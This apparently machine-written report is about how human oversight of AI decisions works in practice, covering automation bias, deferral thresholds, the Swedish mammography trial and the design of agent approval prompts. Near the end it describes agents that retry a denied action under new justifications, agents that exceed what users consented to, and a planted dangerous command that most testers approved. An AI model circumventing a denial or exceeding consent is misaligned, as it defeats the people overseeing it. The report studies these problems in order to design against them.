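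*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would abandon a wrong classification after seeing evidence against it. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of patients recovering with it and 20% without it. After each patient, the physicians learned whether that patient had recovered.

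The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

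A physician who treated 78% of the "high" group left only about seven of those patients untreated, too few to show clearly that people recover just as well without the drug. But anyone could have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often.

It is less clear whether the AI caused the effect. In an earlier study that did not attribute the labels to an AI, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among internet volunteers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Vinas and colleagues also concede that physicians who knew nothing about the disease may have been sensible to defer to the system. The participants reported their own profession and had none of the patient history that doctors normally use.

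Claims reviewers know their subject and have the file in front of them, so they should find it easier to disagree with automated advice. But they rarely learn how a claim turned out, while the physicians learned the outcomes of their cases immediately.

### How much harm wrong advice does

Studies that report only what happens when the software is wrong can make advice look worse than it is. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those figures held at any error rate, the AI would improve accuracy overall unless it was wrong more than about 74% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so their break-even point was about 58%. The figures probably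 wouldn't hold in practice, because people react differently to a system that is often wrong.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. Because this is a share of errors rather than of scans, it could be large even if the clinicians made few mistakes overall. The task was also narrower than a clinic appointment, where a doctor can bend the knee and ask how the injury happened.

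People can also see the right answer and still act on the wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee doctors, wrong AI estimates had little clear effect on how the trainees rated breast images. But in 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they changed the treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3%. A claims reviewer might similarly write "pipe burst" in the notes and still approve the refusal. An insurer that tests only whether its reviewers can find the facts would miss this error.

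Evidence from real practice is scarcer and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which physicians' notes were so similar with and without a chatbot's help that a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison didn't examine what they did when it was wrong.

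### When people rely too little

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley attribute under-reliance mostly to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims contain a forged invoice. Even a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the 990 honest claims will raise about 59 flags a day, about 50 of them false. After checking these flags for a week, reviewers will probably start to dismiss them, including the nine each day that are right.

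Sánchez reports an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the model's alerts were false, so a nurse would usually have been right to ignore one. The model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

People also reject good advice when they already have their own answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI programs. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two programs, and then gave its final answer. Teams failed to adopt correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and dropped correct answers for wrong suggestions in 1.7%. The rate of failing to adopt correct suggestions rose to 64.5% when one of the two programs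 agreed with a team's wrong answer.

Several features of the tournament favoured under-reliance. The players were experts who had committed themselves first, the programs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the question writers had tried to make the questions hard for AI. Yet the same teams relied too much on the programs in another part of the game, where they could let a program answer alone or silence it. Gor and colleagues estimated that 73% of decisions to silence a program came too late.

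Under-reliance can lead to worse decisions when the software is better than its users. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, and those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression, and that others had written poor prompts, but they didn't test either explanation.

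The claims reviewers will probably rely too much on the tool's verdicts, which are usually right and arrive before the reviewer has formed an opinion, and too little on its fraud flags, which are usually wrong.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on a tool for years may also become worse at the work itself. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible adenomas on the video. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

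According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after it. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study also doesn't show whether the decline lasted, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort.

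A decline of this kind matters when the software is off or makes a mistake. While the software works, patients may still be better off overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

People can also keep repeating the software's mistakes after it stops advising them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong about all ten images of one type. The researchers then showed new images without the AI. In an experiment with 198 people, those who had not been warned about AI errors went on misclassifying that type of image about twice as often as those who had read a warning.

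A new claims reviewer could learn a bad rule in the same way. If the tool tends to treat any mention of damp as a slow leak, the reviewer may do the same even when the tool is down.

### Which remedies change behaviour

Organisations turn most readily to training as a remedy, but lectures alone seem to do little. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias and that simple practice didn't overcome complacency. The 44 physicians in the language-model trial followed wrong advice despite their 20-hour course. No untrained physicians took part, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

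Letting people experience failures during training works better. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make some wrong diagnoses in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. For the insurer, this suggests including claims that the tool got wrong in the training course and letting new reviewers be misled by them.

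Vicente and Matute tested whether telling people how accurate an AI is makes them less likely to follow its wrong advice. Before the task, they told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about accuracy. On the images where the AI gave wrong advice, the error rate was 13% for students warned that 20% were wrong, 20% for those told that 80% were correct, and 29% for those told nothing. Both statements give the same accuracy, but only the warning had a statistically significant effect, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The warning didn't make students less accurate when the AI was right.

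A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the next experiment. In a third experiment, people who had read the warning still made more errors than people who worked without any AI. Anyone could do this task by looking carefully at the colours, so the warning only had to make people look. A warning may help less where advice is harder to check. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

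The students whom Vicente and Matute told nothing guessed the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% against a true rate of 17%, but they still followed its wrong advice more often than the other two groups did. People can evidently know how often a tool fails without knowing which cases to doubt. A note that the tool often misreads handwritten reports might help a reviewer more than an error rate of 2%.

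Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explaining the AI's advice reduced over-reliance and others in which it increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis that found explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez suggests that the results are mixed partly because many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without reflecting how the system reached its answer.

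Explanations seem to work better when they make the advice easier to check. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But teams also trusted explanations for superficial features such as quotation marks, which did not indicate whether the answer was right. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on displays that show what an automated system is doing and why. When people were responding to a system's proposals, their awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload. More than half the experiments had military settings, and the results varied with the task.

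This evidence supports the claims tool's use of page references rather than a paragraph arguing for refusal. A reviewer who is referred to page nine can check the verdict in a minute, whereas a well-written argument mostly gives them a reason to skip the page.

Changing the work itself has some of the firmest support as a remedy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes it as well established that periodically returning control to people can prevent complacency, and presents a computer model that reproduces the effect. Having reviewers decide some claims with the recommendation hidden, which is meant to keep up their skills, might therefore also keep them alert. The experiments behind the finding involved people monitoring automated systems, so the insurer would need to compare how often reviewers catch errors before and after the change to see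 whether it works for claims.

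## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Each review costs the insurer $20, whether or not the reviewer finds anything wrong. Reviewers also miss some errors and occasionally introduce new ones, so a review can leave the insurer worse off than if it had trusted the tool.

### The expected-cost rule

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that the tool is wrong about this claim
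- c, the catch rate
- f, the rate at which reviewers spoil correct outputs, turning a right recommendation into a wrong decision
- L, the loss from a wrong decision
- R, the cost of a review

If nobody reviews the claim, the insurer can expect to lose p·L. If somebody does, the insurer pays R and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error (probability p·(1−c)) or spoils a correct recommendation (probability (1−p)·f). Review pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

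p·c·L − (1−p)·f·L > R

The first term is what the reviewer saves by catching errors, and the second is the damage the reviewer does. Solving for p gives the threshold above which a person should see the claim:

p > (R + f·L) / ((c + f)·L)

For the claims tool, L is $400 and R is $20. If reviewers spoil 1% of correct recommendations and catch 60% of errors, the threshold is 24/244, or about 0.098. A reviewer should therefore see any claim that the tool has at least roughly a one in ten chance of getting wrong. With perfect reviewers, the threshold would be 0.05.

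In one experiment on confirmation steps, people caught only 13.6% of errors. At that rate, the threshold rises, and review is worthwhile only for claims that the tool has at least about a 41% chance of getting wrong.

Suppose the tool is wrong about 60 of its 1,000 daily claims, and 30 of those errors are in the 100 claims that include a handwritten report. The table shows how much the insurer gains or loses each day under each of two review policies, compared with reviewing no claims.

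| Policy | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 claims | −$9,360 | −$20,496 |
| Review the 100 with handwritten reports | +$4,920 | −$648 |

Choosing the right claims for review turns a large loss into a gain, but only if reviewers catch most of the errors. An insurer that based its review rule on a 60% catch rate would lose money every day if reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, and it wouldn't see the problem in its approval log.

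The insurer also needs a catch rate measured on the handwritten claims themselves. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors overall may do much worse on smudged handwriting, which is hard for people too. But reviewers who see only handwritten claims might stay more alert, because people give up a search sooner when errors are rare, and the tool is wrong on 30% of those claims instead of 6%. The insurer can't tell which effect is stronger without measuring the catch rate again after it introduces the rule.

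### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software can also ask a quick question instead of handing over the whole case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, worked out when it should. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut filled in the appointment if the probability was high, asked the user if it was moderate, and did nothing if it was low.

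Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected value of acting is the value of a wanted action times the probability that the user wants it, plus the value of an unwanted action times the probability that the user doesn't. The program calculates the expected values of asking and of doing nothing in the same way, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but slightly worse than taking a wanted one without asking, so it has the highest expected value when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle range. This produces two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

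Suppose the claims tool flags a file as possibly missing a document and can e-mail the customer for it. A needless e-mail costs $30 in delay and annoyance, and failing to send a necessary one costs $50. Asking the reviewer costs $5 and always leads to the right choice. If q is the probability that the document is missing, the average cost is (1−q)·$30 for sending the e-mail without asking and q·$50 for doing nothing. The tool should ask once q·$50 exceeds $5, and send the e-mail without asking once (1−q)·$30 falls below $5. The first row of the table gives the resulting thresholds, and the other rows show how they change with the circumstances.

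| Situation | Do nothing | Ask the reviewer | Send the e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | below 10% | 10% to 83% | above 83% |
| The reviewer can cancel the e-mail for an hour, so a needless one costs $10 | below 10% | 10% to 50% | above 50% |
| The reviewer is busy with storm claims, so asking costs $15 | below 30% | 30% to 50% | above 50% |

The tool can act on weaker evidence when an action is easier to reverse. As interruptions become more expensive, the range in which it should ask narrows, and if a question cost more than $18.75, the tool should never ask.

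Horvitz also described ways to avoid a bad guess or a badly timed question. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. It also waited before offering help, because people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to open the calendar.

LookOut's users only had to say what they wanted, which they knew, but reviewers using the claims tool would often have to judge what is true, and they can get that wrong. The $5 figure is correct only if reviewers make no mistakes. An insurer would have to add the cost of wrong answers, so the calculation would again depend on the catch rate.

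### Deferral step by step

The expected-cost rule requires a value of p for every claim. In deferral, the software passes a case to a person instead of settling it, and p usually comes from a confidence score. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* how to build such a score for a fact-checking task. They gave the language model GPT-4o a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Before producing a word, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The raw score was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

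A raw score needs calibration before it can be read as a probability. Of all the cases with a calibrated score of 0.9, about 90% turn out to be true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky sorted the statements into 200 bins by raw score and replaced each score with the actual share of true statements in its bin. The insurer could do the same with old claims for which it knows the right decision. If the tool was wrong about 12% of the claims it had scored as 95% certain, p for those claims is 0.12.

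Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for choosing cases. A tool that is wrong on 6% of claims and gives every claim a 0.06 probability of error is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which claims are more likely to be wrong.

The insurer can set the threshold at 0.098, using the formula, if it trusts its figures for c and f. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured the threshold directly. They had 1,501 people assess 30 statements each with the AI's calibrated probability on the screen, then compared people's accuracy with the AI's at every level of that probability. The AI was more accurate when it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people were more accurate in between. At a probability of 0.5, the AI was right half the time and people were right 62% of the time.

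A threshold doesn't account for how many reviewers are at work. If 100 claims exceed it and the staff have time for 60, the insurer should choose the 60 where review saves the most, which may not be those with the highest p. With a 60% catch rate, reviewing a claim with a 20% chance of a $400 error saves about $25 after costs, while reviewing one with a 5% chance of a $4,000 error saves $62. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proves a similar result for the related problem of when to show a person supporting information on a limited budget. The best policy there is to show the information when it should reduce the person's expected losses by more than a threshold amount.

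Staff limits matter most when many claims need review at once. After a storm, 300 claims might exceed the threshold instead of 100. If the reviewers rush through all of them, the catch rate drops, and reviews that would have saved more than they cost no longer do. Letting some claims wait is probably better.

Finally, the insurer needs to audit a random sample of the claims that the tool settles alone. Otherwise, it learns the right answer only for claims that a person reviewed, and it can't check whether the scores below the threshold are still accurate. Suppose the tool settles 900 claims a day and is wrong about 3.3% of them. Auditing 20 a day costs $400, and four working weeks of audits would find about 13 errors. From that, the insurer could estimate that the true rate is between about 2% and 5%, which is precise enough to detect a jump to 10% but not a drift to 4%. The auditors should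 decide each claim without seeing the tool's verdict, which might lead them to overlook its errors.

### Learned deferral

A confidence score shows where the tool is likely to make mistakes, but a person may be just as likely to make them there. If the tool misreads 30% of smudged reports and reviewers misread 28%, sending claims with smudged reports to reviewers barely reduces the error rate.

Learned deferral tries to solve this by training the router, the part of the software that decides who gets each case, on past cases that include the correct answer, the software's answer and a person's answer. The router learns to predict which kinds of cases people handle better than the software. Mozannar and Sontag published one of the best-known methods in 2020. For the claims tool, this means replacing the single figures for c and f with separate estimates for each kind of claim. A router might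 learn that reviewers are good at telling a burst pipe from a slow leak but no better than the tool at spotting a forged invoice.

This approach requires more data. The insurer would need people's decisions on thousands of claims, including many that the tool would normally settle alone, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each.

### When the scores stop being right

Both methods assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the training data. Suppose the insurer calibrated its tool on ordinary claims, and after a storm the tool gives flood claims a p of 0.05 when it is wrong about 15% of them. These claims all fall below the threshold, so the tool settles them without review. Each review would have saved the insurer $12.60 on average, so at 300 such claims a day it loses $3,780 a day. Reviewers don't notice the problem because they never see these claims. They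 are more likely to notice when the tool sets p too high, because their queue fills with claims it had judged correctly.

Learned deferral can fail in more ways because it also depends on the people. If the reviewers who understood plumbing retire, the router keeps sending burst-pipe cases to their replacements. Changing what reviewers see on the screen can also make the router's predictions wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that a router relying on people's accuracy without AI advice would have predicted 61% accuracy on statements the AI considered likely false and 74% on those it considered likely true. When people saw a simplified version of the AI's assessment, their actual accuracy was 73% and 78%.

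The insurer can add review triggers that don't depend on the score. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes calling a person when an action has a large impact, confidence is low, or a case falls outside the range the system covers. A simple version for the claims tool would send a reviewer every claim from a postcode under a flood warning.

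Cheng and Cheng also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate them. This is risky because reviewers who have stopped reading also approve everything, so the tool would take over more work as people checked less carefully. The insurer should loosen its review rule only if audits or a measured catch rate justify it.

### The person, the AI or both

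A reviewer who gets a deferred claim could see the tool's recommendation or start from scratch. The evidence is mostly against the idea that two opinions are better than one. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks such as writing. Combining people and AI tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

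Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked into why this happens. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it.

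The average effect was zero because radiologists improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, which alone would only have wasted some of the prediction's value. They also treated the prediction as independent of their opinion, although both were based on the same X-ray. A claims reviewer makes the second mistake by reading the word "damp" in a report, seeing that the tool recommends refusal, and counting these as two reasons to refuse when the recommendation was based only on that word.

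Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, based on the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at zero. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should read almost every X-ray. If a missed diagnosis cost very much more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help, but many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

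This was a calculation from experimental data for one condition at a time, and no hospital has tried it on patients. Radiologists who knew they were getting only cases that were difficult for the AI might also read them differently.

The fact-checking study tested its policies on new participants. The table gives the share of statements classified correctly. The figure for the AI alone was calculated from its scores.

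| Who decides | Do people see the AI's assessment? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the others made no significant difference. The assessment is worth showing if people have to make every decision. The participants were members of the public checking facts from Wikipedia, and they overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

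The best division also changes as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly on its own with web access. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and dividing the work was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. Having people make every decision with Sol's advice would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's scores just as they did to GPT-4o's.

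A theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion. If people double-count evidence they share with an AI, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person. When the two have nearly the same information, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. People who combined the evidence correctly would always add something. So the best claims for the insurer to defer are those where the reviewer can get information that the tool can't, for instance by phoning the plumber.

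### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest real test of routing by score is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Scans with low and intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans got a single reader.

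Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include those the readers missed.

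Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results for about 106,000 women:

| Measure | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

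Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 interval cancers against 93. That difference could easily be chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers stay the same. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra cancers were probably worth finding because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

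So the Swedish programme saved almost half the reading work without a sign of harm. The trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images, and a radiologist still looked at every scan. It supports varying how much human attention a case gets, but provides little evidence about giving some cases none. In a different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). England began a larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

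### What expected cost leaves out

The insurer decided earlier that a person must be involved in every refusal, because a family wrongly refused loses far more than $400. Raising L in the rule would not ensure this. As L grows, the threshold falls, but never below f/(c + f), which is about 1.6% here. When the tool is less likely than that to be wrong, reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, so raising L makes review look worse.

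The formula goes wrong because it assigns the same loss to both kinds of mistake. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the family $5,000, while wrongly paying a claim still costs the insurer $400. Reviewing a claim that the tool wants to refuse is then worthwhile when p·c·$5,000 − (1−p)·f·$400 exceeds $20, which happens when p is above about 0.8%. Almost every refusal now qualifies for review. Counting the loss to whoever each mistake harms solves much of the problem and keeps the formula.

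Rare disasters are harder to include in the rule because it treats each claim separately, while one software error often affects many claims. An update that misapplies one exclusion could make the tool refuse every flood claim in a town overnight, and the harm to 300 families with nowhere to live is more than 300 times a small administrative loss. The probabilities are also unreliable for rare, serious errors, where they matter most. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 would turn up in an audit of 20 claims a day about once in two years. It makes more sense to limit the damage in advance, for example by stopping the tool after an unusual number of refusals, than to rely on an estimate of p.

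Cost also determines whose claims a person reviews. If L depends on the size of the claim, reviewers will mostly see large ones, and a family refused $300 it badly needs may never reach a person. A tool that is overconfident about claims in broken English will settle more of them without review. Customers can reasonably expect fair treatment from the insurer, even if treating some unfairly saves money overall.

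Some people also want a human decision for its own sake. A customer may want to explain what happened to someone who can understand it and who has to answer for the refusal. Some places limit fully automatic decisions by law, partly for such reasons. A customer may gain little from a human decision that is more often wrong. This is some reason not to make people decide every case, but a weaker reason to stop refused customers from asking for a person. If the insurer promises a human decision, it hardly provides one when the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors.

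*Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) proposes weighing several criteria to decide when a person should step in, though its methods still need field testing. Weighing suits goals such as speed and convenience better than it suits rights, because a large enough saving could always outweigh a right. The insurer would do better to set a few fixed rules first, such as having a person review every refusal, and then use expected cost to divide the remaining claims between people and the software.

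## Designing confirmation steps

When a claim meets the insurer's rule for human review, the tool has to stop until a person responds. The designer of this confirmation step has to make six decisions, even though the step may appear on screen as just an "approve" button. The table applies these decisions to refusals.

| Part | What the designer decides | Refusals in the claims tool |
|---|---|---|
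| Trigger | What makes the tool stop | Every refusal |
| Content | What the reviewer sees | The clause, the pages behind each finding, and any evidence against it |
| Response | What the reviewer must do | Open the deciding page, then approve or change the decision |
| Default | Which answer takes the least effort | Neither, because both buttons take one click |
| Time limit | How long the tool waits | Two working days |
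| Refusal or silence | What happens if the reviewer says no, or nothing | "No" sends the file to a person for good; silence sends it to a second reviewer, and no letter leaves |

The last row matters because software can treat silence as consent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a permission system for AI agents that instead asks the user when a rule is missing or the software can't confidently classify an action.

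Designers also need to define what happens after a reviewer says no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, reports that agents by design look for another route after someone denies a request. Suppose the tool proposes refusing a claim under the slow-leak exclusion, and the reviewer rejects the proposal. The tool then proposes the same refusal under a maintenance clause, and then under two more clauses. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each attempt would stop all four only about 13% of the time.

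Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can keep trying after a command is blocked, but only up to a limit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that blocks risky commands. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent asks the user what to do, or shuts down if no user is available.

### What the reviewer sees

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step, which can look harmless when the problem was caused by an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would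 break the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
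| The details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the gain from rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement of consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 with each screen. On average, half the requests they saw contained a violation, which would keep most people alert.

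The best screen repeated the user's instruction word for word, showed the exact action as the system had recorded it, stated the combined effect in one place, and linked that statement to the evidence. Hossain and colleagues also want the software to check again if the action changes after the person approves it. In the claims tool, the statement might read: "This letter refuses the whole $6,000 because the leak was slow. Pages four and nine describe the leak." This screen takes 17 seconds longer than a short description, which would add about two hours of work a day across 450 claims.

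Such a statement is only as reliable as the software that writes it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 89.2% of the violations, and a reviewer would have had no warning of the rest. If the claims tool has misread page nine, its summary will repeat the mistake, so the reviewer still needs the page itself.

Approval prompts for programming agents often work poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the approval step was a factor in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but approving it authorises everything in the script. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

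### Habituation and approval fatigue

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that repeatedly turns out not to matter. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct refusals may approve the 201st before reading it. Writers on AI agents use the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention among people who must approve too often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans for whole pieces of work. The approval rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

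In one study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor did a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

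Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The testers in this staged project didn't own the code, would have lost nothing if the database had been deleted, and may mainly have wanted to finish. Developers guarding their own work would probably block more than 13.6%, although real mistakes can be harder to spot than the planted command, which was clearly dangerous. The experiment shows that people can approve something alarming without taking it in, and that an automated check isn't affected by fatigue in the same way. We can't infer from it how often a hospital's database administrator would approve the deletion of patient records.

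Anthropic sells the product that the experiment favours, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier engineering account explains why. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Users know what they consented to, such as whether a request to "clean up" some work included erasing its history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every prompt.

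Evidence of habituation also comes from real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest.

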